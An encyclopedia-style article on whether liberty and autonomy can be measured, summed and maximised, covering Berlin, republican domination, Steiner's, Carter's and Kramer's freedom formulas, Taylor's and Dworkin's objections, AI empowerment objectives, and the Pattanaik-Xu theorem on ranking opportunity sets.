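# Whether liberty and autonomy can be treated as quantities to maximise

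## What it means to treat freedom as a quantity

In political philosophy, liberty is the condition of a person whom others do not obstruct or, on a rival reading, of one who controls their own life. Autonomy is the related idea of living by one's own motives and reasons. People speak of both as matters of degree, as when they say that a new law reduces freedom, that one country is freer than its neighbour, or that a good education makes children more autonomous. Some philosophers, economists and designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems take this language literally. If freedom comes in amounts, a government or an algorithm might estimate them, add them up across a population and act to maximise the total. Critics reply that no such amounts exist, that more freedom is not always better, or that nobody should sacrifice one person's freedom to increase the total.

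### Negative and positive liberty

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative liberty from positive liberty. Negative liberty is the absence of obstacles that other people place in the way of a person's actions, and it concerns the size of the area in which others leave that person alone. Positive liberty concerns who or what decides what a person does, and a person has it to the extent that he or she is self-directed.

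The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives an example of someone who has negative liberty but lacks positive liberty. A driver turns left at a fork and right at a crossroads. The roads are clear and nobody is stopping her from going another way, so as a driver she has full negative liberty. But she is an addicted smoker hurrying to the tobacconist before it shuts. On the positive reading she is not free, because she is acting on a craving she wishes she did not have, and it will probably make her miss a train she badly wants to catch.

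Negative liberty is the easier of the two to picture as a quantity. Berlin wrote, "The wider the area of non-interference the wider my freedom". But the size of the area depends on what counts as an obstacle. Berlin excluded mere incapacity, so on his view a man who cannot jump ten feet into the air is not unfree for that reason. Poverty is a harder case. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that a lack of money exposes people to interference, since the shopkeeper or the police will stop anyone who tries to carry a jacket out of a shop without paying. Two officials who agree on every fact about a poor town could therefore report different amounts of negative liberty there without either of them miscounting.

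Most defenders of negative liberty hold that it does not depend on what a person wants. If it did, a perfectly contented slave would be free, and an official trying to increase total freedom could do so simply by persuading people to want less.

Positive liberty has a different weakness, which greatly worried Berlin. A ruler who claims to know what people's "real" selves want can force them to do it and call the result their freedom. An official maximising positive liberty in that sense would count dragging the smoker past the tobacconist as a gain in freedom. John Christman, a philosopher who defends positive liberty, avoids this by asking only how a desire came about, not what it is for, so on his account such force never makes anyone freer.

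Republicans (members of a tradition of thought, not a party) find both readings inadequate. The slave of a kindly master who never interferes may have wide negative liberty, and Berlin accepted a similar result for the subjects of a liberal-minded despot. Philip Pettit and other republicans still call the slave unfree because of domination, which is subjection to another person's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that person uses it. Defenders of negative liberty answer that such power makes interference more probable, and that a good measure would take the probability into account. Republicans reject this answer because what matters to them is whether the master could interfere with impunity. The disagreement matters for measurement because the republican idea looks more like a legal status than a number such as a probability.

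### Autonomy and its two components

Roughly, freedom concerns whether a person can act on a desire, and autonomy concerns whether the desire is the person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) draws this distinction but cautions that some versions of positive liberty amount to the same thing as autonomy. Other writers include both matters in autonomy. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides it into agency, which requires meaningful options and the ability to act on one's values, and authenticity, which requires that those values and motives are not the product of manipulation or some other distorting influence. A racially biased algorithm that keeps patients from health care damages their agency, while a recommendation system that finds and exploits a user's weaknesses damages authenticity.

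The number of options people have and their freedom from manipulation can move in opposite directions. An online shop might add thousands of products while steering its customers' tastes towards whatever earns it most. Anyone who wants a single figure for the customers' autonomy has to decide how much manipulation a thousand extra products can make up for, and the definition gives no way to decide that.

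Authenticity is also hard to observe. Prunkl, following Christman, suggests that a decision is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after critical reflection. Testing this requires asking people about their decisions as well as watching what they do, and their answers may mislead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes a hypnotist who implants both a desire and the person's approval of it on reflection.

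Autonomy is not always a matter of degree, either. Philosophers use "basic autonomy" to mean the minimal status of an independent adult who can speak for themselves. Most adults, including the smoker, have it, and it protects them from other people's well-meant meddling. "Ideal autonomy" is a goal that few people, if any, reach. People can be closer to or further from that ideal, but it makes much less sense to say that one adult has more basic autonomy than another. A government trying to increase basic autonomy would have little to do for most of its citizens beyond leaving it intact.

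### One freedom and overall freedom

An option is an action or outcome that a person can choose, and an opportunity set is all the options a person has at one time. A particular freedom, such as the freedom to leave the country, concerns a single option, while overall freedom is how free a person is in total. The two can change independently. For example, if the police enforce a ban on a protest march only by arresting marchers afterwards, the ban does not, strictly speaking, prevent anyone from marching. But it removes the combined option of marching on Saturday and going to work on Monday. Ian Carter, the philosopher who wrote the first book-length study of the subject, uses this kind of reasoning to show that a law can reduce overall freedom without removing any particular freedom.

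Some philosophers think the total doesn't matter. Michael Garnett sets out a now-standard distinction, also from Carter, between two kinds of value a liberty can have. Its specific value is its value as liberty to do some particular thing, like practising a religion. Its non-specific value is its value simply as liberty. If freedom has only specific value, a government needs a good list of liberties but doesn't need a total. Ronald Dworkin and, in his later work, John Rawls took roughly this view. They treated a demand for "maximal" or "equal" liberty as shorthand for an adequate list, chosen by appeal to values other than liberty itself.

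### What the numbers would have to mean

*Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote, 2021) defines measuring freedom as assigning numbers to people so that relations between the numbers (notably their order, differences and ratios) represent relations between the people's degrees of freedom. Many scales represent only some of these relations.

An ordinal scale represents only order. If a prisoner is assigned 1, a parolee 2 and an ordinary citizen 3, the numbers rank the three from least to most free, and 1, 2 and 50 would give the same ranking. The equal gaps in the first set therefore don't imply that release on parole and the end of parole are equally large gains in freedom.

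On a cardinal scale the differences carry information too. If the three people score 2, 10 and 12 on such a scale, release on parole brings four times the gain that the end of parole brings. To add that the citizen is six times as free as the prisoner takes a true zero as well. (Temperature in Celsius lacks one, which is why 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.)

Adding up freedom across people also requires a common scale. Suppose a council closes a street to cars. Ana, who drives, loses 3 points of freedom, and Ben, who walks, gains 4. If a point on Ana's scale is the same size as a point on Ben's, total freedom rises by 1 point. If her points are twice as big, total freedom falls. Anyone who tries to add up happiness faces the same difficulty. Freedom seems somewhat easier to compare because locked doors and laws, unlike feelings, are public facts, but this advantage shrinks once the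 measure weights each option by how much it matters to the person who has it.

Cote also warns against treating the measurement of freedom as a search for a better instrument. People who disagree about how to measure freedom usually disagree about what it is, so more data will not resolve their disagreement. Economists who disagree about the rate of inflation, by contrast, broadly agree on what inflation is.

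### Maximising, securing enough and constraining

Suppose an office has a sound measure of freedom and can choose between two policies for three people. The first leaves them with scores of 9, 9 and 1, and the second leaves them with 6, 6 and 5. An office that maximises the total chooses the first, because 19 is more than 17. An office that wants everyone to have enough, and sets enough at 4, chooses the second. Once everyone has at least 4, it has no further reason to raise anyone's score.

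A constraint, unlike either of these, limits which actions are permissible, even when crossing it would bring a better total. Suppose the office can bring about the second policy only by jailing an innocent opponent for a month. The final scores are still 6, 6 and 5, and everyone still has enough. An office under a constraint against jailing the innocent must give up the policy anyway. Constraints can limit the pursuit of any goal, including economic growth and freedom itself.

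Political writers have demanded several of these things in the name of liberty. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview by Costella (2021), Carter lists "most extensive", "sufficient", "equal" and "maximin" freedom among the aims that theorists have defended. Maximin means making the smallest share as large as possible, which here favours the second policy. A maximiser therefore need not be indifferent to how freedom is spread. Berlin combined an amount with a constraint. He wanted everyone to have a minimum area of personal freedom, surrounded by frontiers that no authority may cross. Outside those frontiers he was willing to trade freedom for other goods. He thought, for example, that compulsory schooling restricts freedom but that ignorance is worse.

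### Four separate claims

A decision-maker who sets out to maximise freedom across a population relies on four claims:

1. Freedom has a measure: numbers can represent how free people are.
2. One person's freedom adds to another's, so that a population has a total.
3. More freedom is better than less.
4. The right response to the value of freedom is to promote it, which means acting so that there is as much of it as possible, whoever has it.

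It is easy to run these together, but someone can reject any one of them and keep the others.

Start with measurement. Options may differ so much in kind that no number covers them all, and there may be no answer to whether a person who can worship but not travel is freer than one who can travel but not worship. Someone who believes this can still hold that opening one door without closing another is an increase, that such increases are good, and that governments should bring them about for anybody they can. She will lack guidance whenever a policy opens some doors and closes others. (Her version of the second claim has to be conditional. Without numbers there is nothing to add, so she can accept only that, if there were numbers, the fact that they belonged to different people would be no bar to a sum.)

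Cohen gave a reason to doubt that different people's freedom can be added together. Each worker in a class may be free to leave it by starting a business, even though there is room for only a few to do so. If there are a hundred workers and room for five, adding up their freedoms gives a hundred exits when only five people can leave. A better way of counting might correct for that. A deeper objection is that one person's gain in freedom does not make up for another's loss, however accurately both are measured. Someone who takes this view can still measure each person's freedom, think that more is better for each, and promote it wherever a change makes some people freer and nobody less free.

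The third claim depends on why freedom is valuable. Cote points out that if freedom matters only as a means to particular ends, more of it need not be better, whereas if it is also valuable in itself, more is always better, other things being equal. A person might accept that freedom can be measured and summed but think that more of it stops adding value after some point. They would promote freedom up to that point and then promote something else.

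The fourth claim can fail even if the first three are true. Respecting a value means not violating it oneself, even when a violation would produce more of it. Kantians hold that people owe each other respect because each is capable of self-government. On a strict version of that view, a minister may not imprison one innocent protester to stop a mob from locking up five. She can agree that five people's freedom is more than one person's, and that more is better, but deny that this settles what she may do. Philosophers still dispute whether she is right.

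Berlin spoke of freedom as wider and narrower, and he wrote that the number and importance of the paths open to people help to measure how free a society is. He also rejected the idea that all values sit on one scale, as if a slide rule could make moral decisions. These views are compatible, because freedom might have a scale of its own even if amounts of it can't be converted into amounts of equality or security.

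### Why governments and algorithms want a number

Economists who study social choice, the theory of how a group should decide between policies, have mostly ranked policies by welfare, meaning how well off people are. A government that wants to maximise welfare needs a welfare figure for every policy it is considering. Some theorists would like to maximise freedom instead, so they need a figure for freedom that is not just the welfare figure under another name. Carter stresses that liberals generally treat freedom as an independent standard of this kind. Berlin saw where such a project could lead when he wrote that once people agree on ends, the only questions left are technical ones that "experts or machines" can settle. An optimising algorithm needs the figure even more than a government does, because officials can work with a vague aim and argue about it as they go, while an algorithm optimises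 whatever its designers have written down.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines such an objective. It scores each person's power in bits according to how many goals that person could attain and how reliably, so someone who can be sure of attaining any one of eight goals has 3 bits. The scores are combined across people and over time, and the AI system favours actions that raise the result, without always picking the best one. The design adopts all four claims, with a limit on the second: some losses of power to one person cannot be made good by any gain, however large, to another who started out equally powerful. Other trades between people are still allowed. An earlier version of the approach, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), lists redistribution of power from some humans to others among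 its possible effects and compares it to what happens when governments maximise welfare. Measuring power in bits also involves a judgement, because it counts a person's move from two attainable goals to four as the same gain as a move from 512 to 1,024. Someone who thinks the first step matters far more can object to the formula itself, apart from any objection to maximising it.

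## Formulas for how free a person is

Berlin spoke readily of wider and narrower freedom, but he doubted that anyone could calculate it. In a footnote to *Two Concepts of Liberty* he listed five things on which the extent of a person's freedom seems to depend:

1. how many possibilities are open to the person
2. how easy or difficult each one is to bring about
3. how important they are, compared with one another, in the person's plan of life
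4. how far deliberate human acts open and close them
5. how much value the person's society, and not only the person, puts on them

He thought that a judgement about someone's freedom had to combine all five, that the result would never be precise or indisputable, and that some kinds of freedom might have no common scale. He was wary of counting even the first item, because possibilities of action "are not discrete entities like apples". Philosophers who have since proposed formulas are more optimistic about counting, mostly because they drop some of the other items.

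### Why most formulas ignore desires

The third item is usually dropped first. In his 1958 lecture, Berlin described freedom as the absence of obstacles to satisfying one's desires. He later withdrew this definition because it would count a contented slave as free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his comparison of shedding desires to ending the pain of a wounded leg by cutting off the leg instead of healing the wound.

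Weighting possibilities by their importance to the person brings back the same problem. Suppose Mara's government allows her to worship but not to travel, and she gives each a weight of 5. Half of what matters to her is open. If she later loses interest in travel and gives it a weight of 1, that share rises to 5/6, or 83 per cent, even though her government still forbids her to travel.

To avoid this result, the philosopher Hillel Steiner and others count everything that nobody stops a person from doing, whether or not she wants to do it.

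### Steiner's ratio and two variants

Steiner published his formula in 1983. As Cote sets it out, the freedom of a person i is

F_i / (F_i + U_i)

where F_i is the number of actions that nobody prevents i from performing, and U_i is the number of actions that other people do prevent i from performing. Someone with six free actions and four prevented ones scores 6/10, or 0.60. A person whom nobody prevents from doing anything scores 1.

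Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, gives Steiner's reason for using a fraction and not simply F, with the example of nuclear power. Its invention gave people a new way to generate electricity, but it also created a new unfreedom, since the authorities will now stop anyone who tries to build a reactor in the back garden. Nobody was preventing that before the invention. A plain count of free actions would include the new freedom but not the new unfreedom.

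Steiner counts an action as prevented only if other people make it physically impossible. A robber who says "your money or your life" therefore leaves his victim free to refuse, which seems wrong. Ian Carter's version deals with this by counting sets of actions that a person could perform together ("compossible" sets, in the jargon). The robber does remove something on this version, namely the combination of keeping the money and staying alive. Carter also weights each set by its physical extent, for reasons that come up below, and takes probabilities into account. One way to write the result is

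(e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + … + eₙpₙ) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

where n is the number of sets, e₁ is the physical extent of the first set, p₁ is the probability that nobody would prevent the person from performing the whole of it, and so on for the others.

The earlier example of the protest march has four sets: marching on Saturday and working on Monday, only marching, only working, and neither. If the police are certain to detain every marcher through Monday, the first set becomes impossible, and the score falls from 1 to 0.75 if the sets are treated as equal in extent. If the police arrest only half of the marchers, p for the first set is 0.5 and the score is 3.5/4, or 0.88. Steiner's original count would stay at 2/2 in both cases.

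Matthew Kramer's variant, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), differs in what F includes. For Steiner and Carter, a person is free to do anything that others don't prevent, even if she is unable to do it. A man born without legs is therefore free to climb Everest unless somebody would stop him. Kramer counts a person as free to do only what she is able to do, and as unfree to do only what she could have done if others had not prevented it. On his account, the man is neither free nor unfree to climb Everest.

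This makes the simple fraction misbehave. Someone who is able to do very little, and whom nobody obstructs, might have 20 freedoms and no unfreedoms and so score a perfect 1. Someone with 5,000 freedoms and 1,000 unfreedoms would score only 0.83. Kramer squares the numerator:

F² / (F + U)

Here F is the number of combinations of actions that the person can perform, and U is the number that other people prevent. The formula multiplies the number of freedoms by the proportion that Steiner's ratio measures. The first person now scores 20 and the second about 4,167. Prevention still lowers the score, because a third person with 5,000 freedoms and no unfreedoms would score 5,000. Kramer also lets the importance of particular freedoms affect the total, but Steiner and Carter do not.

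### How much freer?

Steiner's and Carter's broader definition of F creates a problem. Nobody is preventing anyone from flying to Alpha Centauri, so everyone is free to do it, along with infinitely many other things in an infinite universe. Carter and Steiner (2022) reply that the count should cover only a limited region. Huseynli (2023), in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, adapts this reply by limiting the region to places where at least one person has the power to stop another from acting, which currently includes the Earth but not Jupiter.

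The size of the chosen region can greatly change the ratio between two people's freedom scores, even when their order stays the same. In an example Huseynli uses, the city of Pavia offers 10,000 possible actions. Other people prevent one resident from performing 5,000 of them and a second resident from performing 9,980. Their scores are 0.5 and 0.002, so the first is 250 times as free as the second. Lombardy as a whole offers 100,000 possible actions. If nobody prevents either resident from performing any of the additional actions, their scores across Lombardy are 0.95 and 0.9002, and the first is only about 5 per cent freer.

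Huseynli prefers to drop the fraction and score people by −U, where U is the number of their unfreedoms. The two residents then score −5,000 and −9,980 on either map. This ranks people in a fixed region the same way the fraction does, and the gap of 4,980 stays the same when the region grows. However, −U only makes sense on the broad definition of freedom. On Kramer's definition, a man who can do almost nothing but whom nobody obstructs would get the top score of zero.

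### Counting actions

All of these formulas need a rule for what counts as one action. Otherwise the score can change with how the actions are listed, even if the person's situation stays the same. The person with six free actions and four prevented ones scores 0.60. If someone splits one of the free actions in two, for example by listing "walking in the park" as "walking in the north of the park" and "walking in the south of the park", the score rises to 7/11, or 0.64. Splitting one of the prevented actions instead would lower it to 6/11, or 0.55.

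Garnett quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who objected in 1980 that any set of liberties will be as numerous as any other if someone lists its components finely enough. The liberty to seek public office can be counted as one liberty or fifty. Garnett separates this problem of subdivision from two others. One is that a single kick can score a goal, score a penalty, win the match and relieve the fans, so it is unclear whether the footballer exercises one liberty or four. The other is that an action's consequences continue indefinitely, as when a man pulls a trigger, kills an archduke and starts a world war.

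Carter answers the second problem by counting a bodily movement, such as the kick, as one action, however many ways people describe it. He answers the third by counting only consequences that somebody could have foreseen at the time.

To handle subdivision, Carter divides space and time into an imaginary grid of equal cells. An action counts in proportion to how many cells it and its foreseeable consequences occupy. In one of his examples, which Cote reports, a person can start an avalanche by clapping her hands. Her clap adds more to her freedom than an ordinary clap would, in proportion to the extra space and time the avalanche takes up. If two actions lead to the same events, such as firing a gun with the left or right hand, Carter counts the shared part once.

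This does solve the problem of the list, because describing the same park more finely no longer makes a person look freer. If each of the ten actions has an extent of 1 and a free one is split into two halves, the score is (5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/10, which is still 0.60. Splitting a prevented action has no effect either.

### Testing the grid

Carter says only that the cells should be smaller than any movement the measurer is interested in. Huseynli uses the example of a museum that opens from Monday to Friday to show how cell size affects the score. Counting by days, a visitor has 5 free visits and 2 prevented ones, so he scores 5/7, or 0.71. Counting by hours, and assuming an eight-hour day with an hour's closure for lunch, he has 35 free hours out of 56, or 0.63. The difference looks harmless, because the second figure is more accurate. Huseynli also points out that it is hard to rig a comparison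 by choosing the cell size. A free man with a broken thumb is freer than a prisoner in a straitjacket who can move only his thumb, and a measurer would need cells the size of a galaxy to hide this.

But Carter's fraction, as Cote describes it, compares the paths, or whole sequences of positions, that a person could trace through the grid. This makes the size of the cells a bigger problem. If guards keep Dev out of one room in a building of ten, his score for an hour depends on the unit of time, even though the restriction stays the same. With a one-hour unit, he has ten possible positions, nine of them open, and scores 0.90. With half-hour units, he has 100 possible sequences, 81 of them open, and scores 0.81. With ten-minute units, he scores about 0.53.

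Someone the guards keep out of two rooms would score 0.80, 0.64 and about 0.26 on the same three grids. Dev scores higher on all three, so the ranking stays the same, but he is an eighth freer than the other person on the first grid and twice as free on the third. Carter claims that his measure is cardinal, so that people can use it to work out which societies have the most freedom in total. That calculation depends on the size of the gaps between people's scores.

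Cote wonders in a footnote why Carter counts actions when he could simply measure the volume of space and time that a person can occupy or affect. That would fix Dev's score at 0.90 on every grid, but it would ignore which actions a person can combine. A marcher who faces jail can still get to the street on Saturday or to her office on Monday, though not both. Both places therefore lie within the volume open to her, and the ban would not lower her score. As it stands, Carter's fraction can't both give a stable number and reflect threats.

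It is also unclear whether physical size corresponds to anything people mean by freedom. Carter argues that it captures variety, since very different actions usually lead to events in different places, whereas similar ones overlap. This holds in some cases but not in others. It fails for strolls through identical parks in two different cities, which are similar actions with almost no overlap. It also fails for praising and denouncing the government from the same chair, which are very different actions but overlap a great deal until their consequences diverge.

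Nobody could carry out these measurements in full, and Carter doesn't expect anyone to. He suggests using money as a stand-in, because the market value of people's possessions and skills is a fair guide to how much they can do without others stopping them. To refine this, he would score each person between 0 and 1 on a list of types of freedom and multiply the score by the value of their resources. Cote objects that Carter gives no good reason to multiply, and that the method counts resources twice because the list already reflects what people can afford to do. Multiplying has the awkward result that a person with $100,000 and a score of 0.3 under a harsh regime counts as freer (30,000) than a person with $30,000 and a score of 0.9 under a liberal one (27,000).

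### Traffic lights and churches

Charles Taylor thought that neutral counting was misguided. In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979) he compared Britain with Albania, whose communist government had abolished religion. Albania probably had far fewer traffic lights per head than Britain. Few Londoners worshipped in public, and those who did generally went once a week, but nearly all Londoners had to stop at traffic lights every day. An apologist for Albania could therefore claim that it was the freer country because it restricted fewer acts. Taylor thought this was absurd. He argued that restrictions on religion are more serious because religion matters more to people than crossing a junction without stopping, and he concluded that nobody can judge how free a society is without judging what is significant.

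This comparison of the two countries is weaker than it looks, because a full count along Carter's lines would very likely put Britain well ahead. Albania had few traffic lights partly because its government did not let private citizens own cars. The government also stopped people from emigrating and enforced its bans with prison, which removes an enormous number of combinations of actions at once. A red light delays a driver for a minute and leaves nearly all of her plans intact.

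Taylor's point holds even if the example is imaginary. Two countries could be identical except that one has a great many traffic lights and the other bans a single short prayer. Carter's measure could easily rank the second country as freer. He would have to accept this and say that the prayer matters for reasons other than the amount of freedom it involves. That position is consistent, but it means that a government maximising total freedom would ban the prayer to get rid of the lights.

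Ronald Dworkin went further and denied that there is any such amount. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he considered a city that makes Lexington Avenue in New York one-way. Drivers lose a liberty, yet nobody thinks the city has violated their rights, and it needs no better justification than the general interest. A ban on political speech is different. Dworkin argued that people have a right to free speech because equal concern and respect require it. He rejected the explanation that the ban takes away more liberty, which would have to be the difference if liberty were a single commodity.

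Felix Oppenheim and Kristján Kristjánsson added the logical objection that being free is a relation between people concerning some action, whereas measurement seems to need a property such as mass. In Cote's account, Carter replies that being tall is also a comparison with other people, yet it consists in having more of something measurable, height. Being free likewise consists in having more action available. This answers the logical objection but not Dworkin, who could agree that there is an amount of available action and still deny that it has anything to do with why censorship is wrong.

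Dworkin's alternative, a list of important liberties, still relies partly on quantities. Garnett considers a group whom the authorities allow to assemble for five minutes a year on a mountain top. They are at liberty to assemble, but nobody would say that they have freedom of assembly. That requires *enough* opportunities to assemble, though not that every meeting go ahead, since two crowds can't occupy the same square at the same time. Whoever applies the list must therefore be able to tell how much is enough. Garnett takes this to show that every plausible liberal theory relies on amounts of freedom. The example shows slightly less than the maximiser needs, because a judge can decide that five minutes on a mountain is too little without being able to say how much freedom of worship would make up for it.

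### Weighting freedoms by their importance

One compromise is to count actions and weight them by how much they matter. Suppose the traffic lights prevent 50 units of action and the ban on worship prevents 10. If worship has a weight of 10 and driving a weight of 1, the ban reduces freedom by 100 and the lights reduce it by 50, which agrees with Taylor's view that the ban is the greater restriction.

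Carter rejects this. Once the weights are in place, he argues, the figure measures how well people's freedoms serve whatever the person who chose the weights thinks valuable, rather than how free people are. Someone who already knows how valuable each liberty is doesn't need a total called "freedom", so freedom no longer serves as an independent standard. He also thinks that liberals are badly placed to choose the weights, because they want the state to be neutral between ways of life and because officials often don't know which options are meaningful to whom. The choice matters because it can reverse the ranking in the example. With a weight of 3 for worship instead of 10, the loss from the ban is only 30 and the traffic lights are worse again.

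Carter's case rests partly on the idea, set out earlier, that freedom has non-specific value, so a measure that weights each liberty by its specific value seems to capture the wrong thing. Shnayderman (2019), in *Overall Freedom Measurement and Evaluation*, defends a partly evaluative measure against this charge. The measure depends on both the physical extent and the specific value of people's freedoms. He argues that specific value can be a constituent of non-specific value. Similarly, measuring the water in a glass also measures the hydrogen and oxygen in it, but only as constituents of the water rather than additions to it.

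Shnayderman also argues that measuring even ordinary things involves evaluation when the things are hard to compare. In one of his examples, people could measure food by how well it satisfies hunger, but they usually measure it in calories, probably because they value food in general as a source of energy and worry about it as a cause of obesity. Their choice of unit reflects what they care about, yet nobody concludes that amounts of food don't exist.

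The comparison with food gives him limited support. Values explain why people choose to measure calories, but a laboratory can then count the calories in a cake without judging how good the cake is. Carter could agree, and say that he chose physical extent because available action is what people care about when they care about freedom as such. Weighting each liberty by its value, by contrast, requires an evaluation at every step. Air pollution is a closer parallel. A total that weights each pollutant by the harm it does when inhaled is partly evaluative throughout, yet it is still a useful measure of how polluted the air is. But people agree fairly well about what harms lungs, whereas they disagree about the relative importance of worship and driving, and that disagreement is much of the reason for wanting a neutral measure.

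Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, also concludes that a measure of overall freedom needs both quantities and values. He avoids tying it to a theory of moral rights, because otherwise people who disagree about justice would automatically disagree about who is free. A mixed measure like this seems the most plausible option for matching ordinary judgements about free and unfree societies, but people with different values can't be expected to calculate the same number from the same facts.

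### Whether ignorance makes people less free

Garnett thinks that freedom comes in amounts, but that defenders of negative liberty cannot justifiably rely on them. On the negative view, a person's ignorance or clumsiness doesn't reduce her freedom unless other people are responsible for it. Garnett proposes instead that someone is at liberty to do a thing if and only if she would do it if she tried. He argues that only a definition like this can solve all three counting problems.

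Carter stops subdividing at finite cells because the arithmetic would otherwise break down. Garnett objects that a convenient approximation must approximate something. His definition instead takes its units from what a person can do. Nobody can move an arm along a path specified down to the last atom, so nobody is at liberty to do so. Each person has a finite number of most specific actions that she can reliably perform, and Garnett counts these.

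In the redescription case, a prisoner is in a cell with a combination lock and doesn't know that the combination is 7-3-5-1-9-2-8. Nothing stops him from pressing those keys in that order. Pressing them is the same action as opening the lock, so on Carter's account of actions he is already free to open it. Garnett says that he is at liberty to press the keys but not to open the lock, because he would fail if he tried to open it. His view also keeps the number of liberties finite. A footballer who scores a goal at the exact moment when an asteroid hits Alpha Centauri doesn't gain a further liberty to score at the moment of impact, since she has no idea how to do that on purpose.

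Carter counts only foreseeable consequences. Garnett agrees with this result but similarly questions Carter's justification for it. If ignorance in general doesn't make people unfree, it is odd that ignorance of consequences should make them unfree.

If we include ignorance and incompetence, there are always infinitely many things that a person can't do. U is therefore the same for everybody, and the measure is just F.

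Huseynli, who defends the negative view, replies that the prisoner has one chance in ten million of guessing the right combination. Carter can therefore say that the prisoner is free to leave with a probability of 0.0000001, which is practically the same as being unfree. This gives the right answer, but it seems to concede Garnett's point. The probability is low only because the prisoner doesn't know the combination. If he knew it, the probability would be 1, even though the door, the lock and the guards would be the same. A defender of negative liberty could say that the captors are responsible for his ignorance, since they set the lock and kept the number secret. That would work for prisons, but not for a hiker who can't get out of a forest because she doesn't know where the path is.

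Huseynli has a better objection to Garnett's treatment of subdivision. If an ordinary person takes three seconds to leap into Hyde Park and out again, and Usain Bolt takes two, their units differ in size, and the measurer seems to need a common unit to compare them after all. Garnett could answer that comparing the two counts is enough, and that Bolt has more actions available. But such counts give strange results. A surgeon who can hold each of her ten fingers in any of ten distinct positions has ten billion hand positions to choose from, while someone with half as much control, and so five positions per finger, has fewer than ten million. On a plain count, a difference in dexterity could change a person's measured freedom more than almost any law would. Garnett claims only to have shown that the number exists, and he leaves open how to weight it.

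If ignorance and incompetence are obstacles to freedom, then teaching people and treating their illnesses make them freer, as Garnett concludes. Many people will welcome this conclusion. Garnett says that no non-philosopher he knows would describe a man born without legs as at liberty to dance the bolero. But a government aiming to raise F could close a newspaper and make up the loss by providing swimming lessons. Huseynli would keep "ability" and "freedom" separate, because only other people can be asked to justify the obstacles they create. Steiner's ratio at least records the newspaper's closure separately, though it leaves out swimming lessons entirely.

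### Work in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work concerns what should go into U. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an obstacle makes someone unfree whenever another person causes it, or only if that person is morally responsible for it. The June 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry reports a new argument by Huseynli that the two views may pick out the same obstacles if "responsible" means only that others could ask the person to answer for what they did, not that the person deserves blame. If he is right, two people measuring freedom could disagree about the definition of unfreedom and still count the same cases.

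The entry also highlights research on the diversity of options, including 2025 papers by Gravel and colleagues and by Cote. This work belongs to the branch of economics that uses axioms to rank sets of options. It addresses a weakness of both plain counting and Steiner's ratio, which give a twentieth brand of soap the same weight as a second newspaper.

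## Theorems on ranking choices and on liberty against welfare

Steiner, Carter and Kramer each proposed a formula and defended it with examples. Economists who rank opportunity sets usually start instead with a few axioms, which are conditions that any sensible ranking should meet, and then prove which rankings meet them all. If the only ranking that does is absurd, at least one of the axioms must be wrong, even if it looked harmless.

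### Three modest axioms

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, applied this method to a person who will pick one option from a finite set. Write A ≿ B for "A offers at least as much freedom of choice as B", A ≻ B for "A offers more", and A ~ B for "they offer the same". The ranking has to be transitive, so that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. The three axioms are:

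1. **No choice:** {x} ~ {y}. Any two sets with one option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers any choice at all.
2. **Some choice:** {x, y} ≻ {x}, where x and y are different. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. **Independence:** A ≿ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≿ B ∪ {z}, where z is in neither A nor B. Adding the same new option to both sets leaves their ranking unchanged, and so does taking it away again.

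Only one ranking satisfies all three:

A ≿ B if and only if #A ≥ #B

where #A is the number of options in A. In other words, the person with more options has more freedom of choice, whatever the options are.

The proof starts with two sets of the same size, {a, b} and {c, d}. The no-choice axiom gives {a} ~ {c}, and adding b to both gives {a, b} ~ {b, c}. The axiom also gives {b} ~ {d}, and adding c to both gives {b, c} ~ {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} ~ {c, d}. Swapping one option at a time in this way can turn any set into any other set of the same size without changing the amount of freedom, so all sets of the same size tie.

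The next step compares sets of different sizes. The some-choice axiom gives {a, b} ≻ {a}, and adding c to both gives {a, b, c} ≻ {a, c}. Since all pairs rank equally, as do all triples, every triple ranks above every pair. The same reasoning works at every other size.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms one at a time to find out which one produces the result. If the some-choice axiom required only that a second option never *reduces* freedom, one other ranking would satisfy the axioms, on which every set offers the same freedom. If instead independence held in one direction only, so that adding an option to both sets couldn't upset their ranking but removing one could, the axioms would allow rules that count options up to some cap and ignore the rest. With a cap of three, a town with three newspapers offers more choice than a town with two, and as much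 as a town with thirty. All of these rules treat options as interchangeable, and Foster concludes that the no-choice axiom is the main source of the result.

The capped rules suit someone who thinks that freedom stops growing once people have enough options. They satisfy all the original axioms except half of the independence axiom, so anyone who cites the theorem as proof that every extra option adds freedom is relying on that half.

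The theorem also yields only an ordinal scale, so it doesn't imply that four options provide twice as much freedom as two, and it gives no amounts of freedom to add up across people.

### The train, the blue car and the red car

Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle" and did not recommend it. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees (2004) reports that they regarded their result as a sort of impossibility theorem, and so as a reason to reject or weaken at least one of the axioms.

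They illustrated the trouble with ways of travelling. By the no-choice axiom, {train} ~ {blue car}. Adding a red car to both sets gives

{train, red car} ~ {blue car, red car}

But a person who can choose between a train and a red car seems to have more choice than a person who can choose only between a blue car and a red car. Pattanaik and Xu blamed the independence axiom, under which adding the same option to two sets never changes how they rank. The red car is very different from the train and nearly identical to the blue car, so it should add more choice to a set containing only the train than to a set containing only the blue car.

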